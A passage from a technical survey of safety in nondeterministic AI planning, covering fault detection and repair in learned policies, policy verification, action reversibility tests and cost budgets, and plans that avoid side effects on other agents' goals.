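Faults are more specific than bugs. If the trip began in a garage whose only road led to A, the garage would also be a bug, since the policy may fail from there even though a safe policy exists. But driving from the garage to A would not be a fault, because A is safe.

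A failed run can contain several faults, because a fault's unsafe outcome may not occur. A driver who goes from A to M and arrives with intact tires has still committed a fault at A. If there were another dangerous road from M-ok and the driver took it, the same run would contain a second fault.

### Avoiding failure and reaching a goal

A safe policy does not have to reach the goal. A driver at B-flat whose spare never fits will stay there forever, and this counts as safe. Whether a state is safe therefore does not depend on whether retries eventually succeed, which is the question that separates FONDANT from PRP.

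The unsafe states in the road example, M-flat and X, are exactly the FOND dead ends, but in other problems either set can contain states that the other lacks. If a driver at X could also wait there, X would be safe, because waiting forever avoids M-flat. X would still be a FOND dead end, since only to-M leads toward G. Taking to-X at A would then be option-destroying but not a fault. Conversely, if a user declares running a red light a failure, a car that has run one is in a fail state even if it still has a guaranteed way to reach its destination.

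Schmalz and Jain show how to translate the problem of avoiding fail states into one of reaching a goal:

1. Add an artificial goal state g, which replaces any original goal.
2. Add g to the possible outcomes of every action in every state that is not a fail state.
3. Change every action in a fail state so that the agent stays there forever.

A strong cyclic plan for the new problem can never enter a fail state, because g is unreachable from there. Conversely, if a policy avoids all fail states, every action it takes has g as a possible outcome, so under fairness it must eventually reach g. For example, if the driver can wait at X, waiting can now lead to g, so X has a strong cyclic plan. If to-M is the only action at X, X remains a dead end because the outcome M-flat is a trap.

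PR2 could therefore decide which states are safe. Schmalz and Jain did not test this, partly because their benchmarks are written in the modelling language JANI and would first need translation. The obvious way to turn a goal-reaching problem into an avoidance problem requires already knowing all the dead ends, because it makes every FOND dead end a fail state.

### Searching for failed runs

Random runs of a reasonably good policy rarely fail, so Jain and colleagues steer the runs toward failure. Their program always takes the policy's action but chooses which outcome follows. For each possible outcome, it uses the numbers in the state to estimate the distance to failure. If a truck fails on reaching position 31, its distance at position 28 is 3. The program adds up the distances when failure requires several conditions at once, and takes the smallest when any one condition is enough.

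The program looks ahead either one step or until one state is closer to failure than the others. It then continues from that state, or from one drawn at random, with states closer to failure more likely to be drawn.

The benchmarks included Blocksworld, sliding tiles, Beluga (a logistics problem based on one at Airbus), and control problems such as balancing a pole. In another group of problems, a truck moves along a line, may fail to accelerate or brake, and must not drive past either end. Jain and colleagues ran each version of the search 1,000 times per problem. The distance estimates helped in every domain with uncertain outcomes except Blocksworld, where no version found any failures. They could not steer the search in the control problems, where every action has only one outcome. Unlimited lookahead had the clearest advantage but also took by far the most time.

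The number of failures is weak evidence of how often learned policies are unsafe, because for the control and truck problems Jain and colleagues trained several networks and chose the best unsafe one.

### TarjanSafe

Once the program has a failed run, it must determine which states on that run were safe. Jain and colleagues designed TarjanSafe to do this. It is named after Tarjan's algorithm, which finds groups of states that can all reach one another.

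TarjanSafe tests a state by trying its actions one at a time. For each action, it tests the possible outcomes in the same way, and it moves on to the next action as soon as it finds an unsafe outcome. If every action fails, it permanently marks the state as unsafe. If an outcome is a state it is still testing, it has found a loop, which it provisionally accepts. It can't mark the states in the loop as safe until it has finished testing the state where the loop began, because that state may still prove unsafe. It then marks the whole group together.

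Suppose TarjanSafe tests A and tries to-M first. M-ok is safe, but M-flat is a fail state, so TarjanSafe rejects to-M. It then tries to-X, finds that the only action at X may lead to M-flat, marks X as unsafe and rejects to-X. Finally, it tries to-B. B-ok leads to G, and fit-spare at B-flat either leads to B-ok or loops harmlessly back to B-flat, so A is safe.

When TarjanSafe tries the right actions first, it only has to visit the states of one safe policy. This is often quick because a short loop is enough to stay safe. For example, a truck can stay safe by stopping and parking.

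In other problems, TarjanSafe repeats work many times. Schmalz and Jain give an example with no fail states, which has a start state, then d layers of two states each, then a final state. Every state has one action. From the start and from each layer before the last, that action may lead to either state in the next layer. From the last layer it leads to the final state, and from the final state it leads back to the start.

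Every state lies on a loop through the start, so TarjanSafe can't mark any state as safe until it has finished with the start. Whenever it reaches a state by a new route, it tests that state again. A problem with d layers has 2^d routes from the start to the final state, so with 30 layers it has more than a billion routes but only 62 states.

Schmalz and Jain state that the worst case is at least 2^m, where m is the number of available actions summed over all states. Their example has m = 2d + 2, so its 2^d routes amount to only about 2^(m/2), though the time is still exponential.

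### Working backward from the fail states

An alternative is to start from the fail states and find everything that leads to them. Schmalz and Jain adapted this method from the theory of games in which one player tries to reach certain states and the other tries to prevent it. They call their version Prop-U:

1. Put all fail states on a list.
2. Take a state from the list and reject every action, in any state, that may lead to it.
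3. If a state has no actions left, mark it as unsafe and add it to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

In the road example, Prop-U rejects the same actions as the elimination procedure that finds all FOND dead ends. Unlike that procedure, it doesn't check whether the remaining actions lead to a goal.

Prop-U looks at each possible transition only once, so its running time is linear in the size of the state space, but it failed on the benchmarks. The largest problems have up to 80 integer variables with a bound of 70, which allows more than 10^147 combinations of values. The fail states alone were too many to list, and Prop-U ran out of memory before its first backward step. With binary decision diagrams, the fail states fit in memory, but the diagrams became too large after a few steps.

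### iPI

Schmalz and Jain's own algorithm, iPI (improved policy iteration), searches forward like TarjanSafe but avoids its repetition. Policy iteration starts with some policy, finds where it goes wrong, changes it there and tries again.

iPI works in passes. In each pass it tests the starting state and the outcomes of its actions, visiting every state at most once. If it comes to a state it has already visited in the same pass and has not marked as unsafe, it provisionally accepts that state. It marks a state as unsafe when every action there has an unsafe outcome, and it keeps these marks for later passes. On the problem with 30 layers, one pass through the 62 states is enough.

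A variant of an example by Schmalz and Jain shows that the provisional answers can be wrong. Suppose an agent at S can go to P or Q. The only action at P may lead to Q or to a fail state, and the only action at Q leads to P.

| Pass | What iPI does | States marked as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | goes from S to P and on to Q, and accepts Q because it leads back to P; finds the fail state beyond P; returns to S and accepts the route via Q, which it has already visited | P |
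| 2 | rejects P, finds that Q leads only to P, and has no action left at S | Q, S |

After the first pass, iPI had a policy that goes to Q, then to P, and may then fail. It had already accepted Q when it learned that P is unsafe, so it needed the second pass to correct the mistake.

If a pass marks no new state, every state it has accepted has an action whose outcomes it has also accepted. These actions form a safe policy, so iPI can stop. It can also stop as soon as it marks the starting state. Every other pass marks at least one new state, so with n states there are at most about n passes. Schmalz and Jain's printed pseudocode instead starts another pass whenever it encounters any unsafe state, including one already known to be unsafe. If to-M comes first in the order at A, this version encounters M-flat in every pass and never stops. Starting another pass only after marking a new state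 avoids this.

The next table compares the algorithms, where b is the largest number of outcomes of any action. The best cases assume that a safe policy exists.

| Algorithm | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| TarjanSafe | number of states in the smallest safe policy | exponential in the number of states |
| Prop-U | number of fail states | proportional to b × m |
| iPI | number of states in the smallest safe policy | proportional to b × m × n |

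These costs refer to the size of the state space, so even a polynomial bound doesn't make every problem manageable.

### How quickly the tests find faults

Jain and colleagues compared TarjanSafe with three general algorithms for planning under uncertainty, on up to 1,000 states per problem. Each test was limited to 30 minutes and 12 GB of memory. Value iteration almost always ran out of memory because it builds the whole state space. The other algorithms settled nearly all the states in a fraction of a second. TarjanSafe was the fastest overall, although LRTDP did slightly better on the hardest unsafe states.

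A narrower test allows the safe alternative to differ from the learned policy at most r times on any run. In the road example, replacing to-X with to-B at A is enough if the policy already handles B-ok and B-flat correctly, so A passes with r = 1. Passing shows that a small correction is enough. But if the corrected decision lies on a loop, every repetition counts as another difference, and there may be no finite r large enough. In the experiments, the narrower test missed many bugs and proved states safe no faster than the full test. It was usually faster at proving that no safe alternative exists within the limit, but one may still exist outside it.

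The program looks for faults by going through a failed run backwards, reusing what it has learned about later states. TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86% of the failed runs, and almost always exactly one. Jain and colleagues do not explain the other 14%. Some of these runs may have started in an unsafe state and so contained no fault, and the program may have reached its limits on others.

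Schmalz and Jain used enlarged versions of these benchmarks, with 15 minutes per test. iPI settled almost all states within a second, and overall it did not differ significantly from TarjanSafe. Schmalz and Jain tried the actions in the model's order, in a random order, and in an order based on the learned policy's preferences. The model's order was the fastest, because sorting or shuffling the actions took more time than it saved.

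They then added a domain modelled on the video game Flappy Bird. A bird moves up or down between fixed obstacles, and each move may also carry it to the right. When it reaches the right-hand edge, it starts again from the left, so a safe policy has to keep it flying forever. As in the layered example, many routes meet again later, and TarjanSafe can't mark any state as safe until a loop is complete. On safe states, its running time grew exponentially faster than iPI's. On unsafe states, the two were about equally fast, because TarjanSafe didn't have to try every route to prove that the bird would crash.

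Schmalz and Jain designed Flappy Bird to expose this weakness, so the result confirms that the worst case can occur but not that it is common. iPI's bound is still valuable for an agent that has to test each action before taking it, because an occasional exponential delay could be as bad as no answer. Jain and colleagues mention shielding, in which a separate program overrides dangerous decisions during execution, as a possible use of their results, but neither paper tests it.

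### Repairing the faults

In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues built a program that finds faults in a policy, repairs it and searches again. The policy is a tree ensemble instead of a neural network. Each decision tree checks a series of conditions on the state and ends at a leaf, which contains one number for each action. The ensemble adds up each action's numbers across all its trees, and the agent takes the applicable action with the highest total. Cascioli and colleagues trained ensembles of 20 trees to imitate the neural policies from the earlier benchmarks.

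To repair a fault, the program changes the numbers in the leaves that the faulty state reaches until another action has a higher total. It handles all the faults found so far together and looks for the smallest change that corrects them. Sometimes no such change exists, for example when two states have the same two actions and reach the same leaf in every tree, but the first action is wrong in one state and the second is wrong in the other. The program then adds a tree that separates the two states.

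The repair guarantees a different action but not a safe one. If the faulty decision is to-X at A, the repaired policy might choose to-M, which is also a fault. The program can find that fault in the next round, and because the first fault is still on its list, the next repair must choose to-B. Changing a leaf also affects the other states that share it, so a repair can correct undiscovered faults or create new ones. Cascioli and colleagues prove that, on a finite problem in which every initial state is safe, the procedure eventually produces a safe policy given unlimited time and memory.

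In practice, it had up to 72 hours per problem. The following table shows results for nine of the 21 problems in the paper's main table. The share of unsafe starts is the percentage of initial states from which the policy may fail, measured on up to 10,000 initial states. In problems with enough initial states, Cascioli and colleagues measured this share on states they had not used for the repairs.

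| Problem | Faults found | Unsafe starts before | Unsafe starts after | Runs reaching the goal before | Runs reaching the goal after | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, ignoring costs | 1 | 1.1% | 0% | 92.0% | 77.7% | yes |
| Blocksworld, considering costs | 15 | 1.3% | 0% | 91.8% | 37.3% | no |
| Beluga, 5 jigs | 2,574 | 100% | 0% | 69.4% | 100% | yes |
| One-way line, large | 11,349 | 100% | 1.2% | 0% | 98.8% | no |
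| One-way line, large, icy with parking | 2,431 | 99.9% | 21.1% | 46.2% | 46.2% | no |
| One-way line, small, icy | 23 | 100% | 100% | 88.2% | 90.9% | no |
| Two-way line, large | 14,185 | 80.9% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% | no |
| Two-way line, small, icy | 989 | 100% | 0% | 17.2% | 13.8% | yes |
| Follow Car | 2,224 | 22.4% | 0% | 77.6% | 100% | no |

The program hit a time or memory limit on two of the 21 problems. The share of unsafe starts fell in 18 of the other 19. The exception was the small icy one-way line, where no policy can be safe because the truck may always slide past its packages.

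The repairs corrected many more decisions than those listed. Cascioli and colleagues also tried blocking each listed decision separately, without changing the policy in any other state. In Follow Car, blocking all 2,224 faults this way left the share of unsafe starts at 22.4%, whereas changing the leaves reduced it to zero.

It is harder to tell how many faults the repairs created, because Cascioli and colleagues give only the total for all rounds. The procedure took two to 22 rounds on the problems it finished, and later rounds often found more faults. Some of these may have been there from the start, and others may have come from an earlier repair.

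They conclude that the policies became safer without reaching the goal less often, except in Blocksworld. There the repaired policies sometimes went round in circles, which the procedure counts as safe and so does not treat as a fault. In one version, the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 92% to 37%. Their table also shows a smaller fall, from 17.2% to 13.8%, in the small icy two-way line. In the large two-way line, the policy became much safer but never reached the goal before or after the repairs.

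### Testing compared with verifying a whole policy

A fault is a proven mistake in the model, but failing to find one proves little about whether the policy is safe. In the small icy two-way line, the search for failed runs eventually found nothing more, yet the policy was still unsafe from 29.3% of the initial states. Cascioli and colleagues found the remaining faults and reduced the figure to zero only after they added a verification program, which considers every possible run of the policy. The final measurements found no unsafe initial states for 14 repaired policies, but the verification programs could prove only six of them safe. Most of the other attempts ran out of time or memory.

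A policy without faults may still be unsafe. If a trip starts at X, the car may end up at M-flat, but there is no fault because no decision leads out of a safe state. Also, if the user forgets to list M-flat as a fail state, no decision in the road example is a fault.

Predicate abstraction is a common way to verify a whole policy. The verifier groups states by a few yes-or-no conditions. It connects one group to another if the policy's action in at least one state of the first may lead to a state in the second. As in merge-and-shrink, grouping preserves every real path, so the policy is safe if no path through the groups leads from the initial states to failure. If there is such a path, the verifier checks whether a real run follows it. If none does, it adds a condition that rules out the path and tries again.

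Suppose a policy assigns to-B to A and to-M to X. The single condition "the car is at M with a flat tire" divides the states into two groups, the fail state and everything else. The second group contains X, so it is connected to the fail state, although a car that starts at A never visits X under this policy. Adding the condition "the car is at X" puts X in its own group. No decision leads from the remaining states to X or M-flat, which proves that the policy is safe for a car that starts at A.

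Cascioli and colleagues' default verification program used a version of this method from *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues). *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extended the method for neural networks to models with known probabilities. The program in that paper calculates bounds on the probability of failure from the worst initial state, and it always produces the correct answer given enough time and memory.

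They tested it on 32 combinations of a problem and a small network, with 12 hours and 4 GB of memory each, and it finished 16. For one Blocksworld policy with four blocks, it took about two hours to show that the probability of failure lies between 17% and 19%. For another with eight blocks, it took less than eight minutes to show that the probability is above 95%. On many of the unfinished problems, it established only that the probability is at least 10%. General-purpose verification programs finished only one of the 32.

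Verification of this kind examines only one fixed policy, so it can't determine whether a failure was avoidable or which decision caused it. But when the probabilities are known, it does distinguish likely failures from unlikely ones, whereas the definition of a fault treats them alike. Cascioli and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by letting the user set an acceptable probability of failure. A fault would then be a decision after which no policy could keep the risk within that limit. Their repair method would work unchanged, but finding such faults is an open problem.

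## Tests of whether a nondeterministic action can be undone

The planners and tests described so far judge an action by one stated goal or one set of fail states. An action can be safe for that goal and still make every other goal unreachable. In the road example, a driver at A who wants to reach G should take the road to B, but one who wants to park at X should not, because no road leads from B to X. For the second driver, to-X is safe because it always arrives, and to-B is option-destroying. An agent that does not yet know its next goal can check whether it can undo an action before taking it, since this test does not depend on a goal.

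Researchers first studied this question for actions with a single outcome. *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) tests whether an agent can always undo an action, regardless of the state in which it took the action. It uses planners that handle many possible states together, because checking them one by one can take too long. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) proposes a broad definition of reversibility that covers the earlier ones. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) extends this definition to actions with several outcomes.

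### Weak and strong reversibility

Suppose an agent takes action a in state s. The two definitions are:

- The action is weakly reversible in s if some policy has, from every outcome of a, at least one run that ends back in s.
- The action is strongly reversible in s if some policy is a strong cyclic plan back to s from every outcome of a.

The word "strong" is misleading here, because the way back may contain loops and rely on fairness. Both definitions cover every outcome, so one outcome that the agent can't undo makes the action irreversible in s.

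Med and colleagues give the example of airing a room. The action requires a closed window and opens both the window and the door. Closing the door may fail, but the agent can try again. Closing the window may break it, and no action repairs a broken window. Airing the room is therefore weakly reversible but not strongly reversible.

In a second version, the window can break only if the agent closes it while the door is open. The agent can avoid this by shutting the door before the window, so airing is strongly reversible if the door was closed to begin with. If the door was open, airing is still only weakly reversible, because the agent would have to reopen the door at the end, and the only action that does this also opens the window.

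### Why strong reversibility protects every goal

Let a be strongly reversible in s, and let Q be a policy that brings the agent back to s from every outcome. Take any goal that has a strong cyclic plan P from s. Let R be the set containing s and every state that P can lead to from s. After taking a, the agent follows Q while it is outside R and P once it is inside, stopping if it reaches the goal. This combined policy is a strong cyclic plan:

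1. Inside R, the agent follows P, which never leaves R and always keeps the goal reachable.
2. Outside R, the agent is in a state that Q can lead to, so Q has a path from there to s. The path enters R at s or earlier, and from that point P has a path to the goal.

No outcome of a is therefore a FOND dead end for this goal, and a is not option-destroying. The proof assumes nothing about the goal except that it has a strong cyclic plan from s, so it covers all such goals. If neither P nor Q contains a loop, neither does the combined policy, so the result also holds without assuming fairness. The proof does not cover deadlines or limits on total cost, because the detour may make the agent miss the deadline or exceed the limit.

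Strong reversibility is an exact test of whether an action taken in state s preserves every goal the agent could have guaranteed from s. One of those goals is to be in s, which the agent has already achieved. An action that preserves them all must therefore leave a strong cyclic plan back to s, which is the definition of strong reversibility.

Weak reversibility guarantees much less. If a goal has a weak plan from s, it also has one from every outcome of the action, so no outcome is a classical dead end. But the action may lead to a FOND dead end. Suppose the goal in the first version of the airing example is a closed window. The goal is already true before the agent airs the room, but afterwards the agent may break the window while trying to close it. Med and colleagues write that reversible actions do not lead to dead ends, but for FOND dead ends this is true only of strongly reversible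 actions.

### Safe actions that the agent cannot undo

The test is too strict for an agent with one goal, because the agent doesn't need to keep every other goal reachable. The following table compares the three actions at A.

| Action at A | Goal G still guaranteed | Goal X still guaranteed | Strongly reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| to-B | yes | no | no |
| to-M | no | no | no |
| to-X | no | yes | no |

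No road leads back to A, so the agent can't undo any of these actions, and if it took only reversible actions it would never leave A. But a strong cyclic plan for G exists from both outcomes of to-B.

The test also rejects fit-spare at B-flat, although the driver has no reason to undo it. Once the spare is on, no action makes the tire flat again, so the driver can't return to the starting state.

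Daum and colleagues also considered a more sensible requirement, that the agent can always get back to a state at least as good as the one it left. In the models FONDANT accepts, extra true facts never do harm, so "at least as good" can mean that every fact true in the old state is true again, perhaps along with others. Fit-spare then passes, because when the car has sound tires, every useful fact that was true before is true, and so is one more. The proof above still works under this weaker requirement. To-B still fails, because the car never returns to A.

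In the Triangle-tireworld benchmark problem that Med and colleagues tested, all eleven actions are irreversible, yet FOND planners routinely find guaranteed plans in that domain. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, suggest that checking whether each outcome is reversible could help a FOND planner detect dead ends early. Such a check can show that an outcome is safe if the state before the action was safe, but a failed check doesn't show that the outcome is a dead end.

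### Testing all starting states at once

An agent could test whether an action is reversible in its current state just before taking it, but establishing beforehand that the action is reversible wherever it is applicable saves time during execution. Med and colleagues call this property universal reversibility. They call reversibility uniform if a single policy can undo the action for all the starting states in question.

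Tossing a coin is universally reversible but not uniformly reversible. If the coin showed heads before the toss, the agent can keep tossing until it shows heads again, and likewise for tails. No single policy works in both cases, because a policy depends only on the current state, and when the coin shows heads it would have to stop in the first case but keep tossing in the second.

Med and colleagues give a test for actions that are both universally and uniformly reversible. It first checks that the action changes only variables that its precondition mentions. An action that turns on a radio, even if the radio was already on, fails this check because two different starting states lead to the same result and no single policy can restore both.

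If the action passes, the program plans a way back from each outcome to the precondition, using only actions that involve the same variables. Every other variable keeps its value, so a way back that works in one state works in all of them. A classical planner is enough for weak reversibility, but strong reversibility requires a FOND planner, and Med and colleagues used PRP. The strong policies for different outcomes must also have no state in common, because they might prescribe different actions for the same state.

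A separate test checks for actions that the agent can never undo. It leaves out all variables that the action doesn't mention, as a pattern database does. If the action's precondition is unreachable from at least one of its outcomes in this simplified problem, the action is irreversible in every state.

These tests are sound, but they are incomplete because the only way back may involve a variable that the program has excluded. Med and colleagues applied them to 1,859 actions from 20 benchmark domains, using one problem per domain, and classified about 56% of the actions. Each kind of test took less than 0.2 seconds on average.

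An exact test for arbitrary actions can take far longer. Med, Morak and colleagues (2025), in *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility*, proved that testing weak reversibility is PSPACE-complete and testing strong reversibility is EXPTIME-complete, the same classes as for finding classical and FOND plans. To prove that the strong version is so hard, they turn any FOND problem into a question about a single action:

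1. Add a blank state in which every variable has the value "undefined".
2. Add an action "start" that leads from the blank state to the initial state.
3. Add an action "end" that leads from any goal state back to the blank state.

The agent can undo "start" only by reaching the goal and then taking "end". "Start" is therefore strongly reversible exactly when the original problem has a strong cyclic plan, so a fast test for reversibility would also be a fast FOND planner. The test may be harder when a single policy must work for all starting states. The exact difficulty of that version is unknown, but it is at least as hard as any problem in EXPTIME and belongs to NEXPTIME, the class of problems for which a program can check a guessed solution in exponential time.

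### The cost of going back

Strong reversibility ignores the cost of the return. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo give every action a positive cost and define two budgets. The weak budget is the largest of the costs found by taking the cheapest way back from each outcome. The strong budget is the smallest worst-case cost that any reverse policy can achieve, counting every possible run from every outcome. If every reverse policy contains a loop, no finite strong budget exists. They do not define an average cost because the model has no probabilities.

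One example is a shopping agent for which returning an item costs 10 and every other action costs 1. When the agent adds an item to the cart, the item may be unavailable. The agent can undo either outcome in one step, by removing the item or searching for it again, so the strong budget is 1.

Placing an order is harder to undo. If the order has not shipped, the agent cancels it, searches for the item and adds it to the cart again, at a cost of at least 3. If the order has shipped, the agent must first return the item, which raises the cost to at least 12. The weak budget is therefore 12. There is no finite strong budget, because adding the item may fail repeatedly. Canonaco and colleagues propose that an agent should ask a person before taking any action that has no acceptable strong budget.

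The example also shows that restoring the exact original state can be demanding. The loop arises only because the agent has to put the item back in the cart. A customer who only wanted a refund would need one cancellation or one return, at a cost of at most 10.

Canonaco and colleagues calculate the budgets with planners that minimize cost, under the same restriction on variables that Med and colleagues use. A finite budget found this way is an upper bound, because a lower-cost way back may involve other variables. They tested the same 20 domains and counted 1,871 actions in them.

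| Result | Actions |
|---|---|
| Strongly reversible with a finite budget | 383 |
| Strongly reversible, but only by policies with loops | 506 |
| Weakly reversible, with strong reversibility not established | 11 |
| Irreversible in every state | 158 |
| Not classified | 813 |

The split between the first two rows depends heavily on one domain. Zenotravel accounts for 504 of the 506 actions that need loops, probably because its actions may have no effect and the agent has to repeat them. Twelve of the 383 actions with a finite budget have a budget of zero, so they change nothing. In Forest, the program found a finite strong budget only for actions of this kind.

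With a cost of 1 per action, the median strong budget was 1 and the median weak budget was 5. The weak figure includes Zenotravel, where returning takes about seven steps on average, but the strong figure does not, so the difference does not mean that a guaranteed return needs a smaller budget than a possible one.

Canonaco and colleagues also give a quick test for rejecting a proposed budget. If an optimistic estimate of the cost of restoring the action's precondition exceeds the budget, the action cannot be undone within that budget. When each action cost one unit, the test rejected a budget of 1 for 788 of the 1,178 actions that met the condition on variables, but a budget of 10 for only 64.

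Canonaco and colleagues report that the weak test took about 0.05 seconds per action and the strong test about four seconds, but they give no complexity class. The construction with "start" and "end" also works for strong plans without loops, so deciding whether a finite strong budget exists is EXPTIME-hard too.

According to Canonaco and colleagues, Med and colleagues have published an erratum withdrawing the earlier strong certificates for actions in Beam-walk and Forest. The 2024 paper had listed eight such actions.

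### Protecting a chosen list of goals

An agent can also protect a few goals that matter instead of all possible ones. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, do this for classical planning. One agent carries out a plan for its own goal, and afterwards another agent, or the same one, may pursue a different goal. The user lists pairs of a possible later goal g and an agent i that could reach it at the start, and gives each pair a weight w(g, i). The score of a plan π is then

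score(π) = the sum of w(g, i) over all listed pairs for which agent i can't reach g after π

A goal-preserving plan has the lowest score among all plans for the stated goal. It may still make some listed goals unreachable if no plan can keep them all reachable. If each weight is the probability that the next agent has that goal, the plan minimizes the probability that the next agent cannot reach its goal.

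In one example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals cannot enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, all three goals become unreachable. The truck can clean up to three squares, and a plan that does so leaves only the wood out of reach, though the raccoon has to find a new route to the fountain. Klassen and colleagues therefore define a second score, which counts the plans that no longer work. For the plan with cleaning, this score is 2, because it counts the raccoon's original route as well as the beaver's route to the wood.

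Reversibility might not protect the animals. The proof above assumes that the agent pursuing the later goal can reverse the change. A robot that picks up a screwdriver may be able to put it back, but this doesn't help someone who needs the screwdriver while the robot keeps it. Klassen and colleagues avoid this problem by checking what each agent can achieve with its own actions.

This approach requires someone to choose the goals and weights, and it doesn't protect goals missing from the list. The planner must also look for a plan with the lowest score instead of accepting any plan that works, and checking whether an agent can still reach one listed goal is itself a planning problem. The chosen plan may be longer, as it is for the truck. A later goal also counts as preserved even if it has become much harder to reach, although Klassen and colleagues mention that one could penalize this too.

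Their definitions require only that a plan for the later goal exists in a deterministic model. According to *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022), most other research on side effects uses Markov decision processes (in which outcomes have known probabilities) or similar models.

The elimination procedure from the discussion of MBP can extend the idea to FOND planning. For each protected goal, the planner computes the set of states from which the agent concerned has a strong cyclic plan for that goal. It then looks for a strong cyclic plan to a state that satisfies the stated goal and belongs to all of these sets. Protecting n goals takes n + 1 runs of the procedure. If no such plan exists, the goals conflict, and the planner needs weights to choose between them. The goals conflict at A if the stated goal is G and the protected goal is X, because a car that has arrived at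 G can't get to X.
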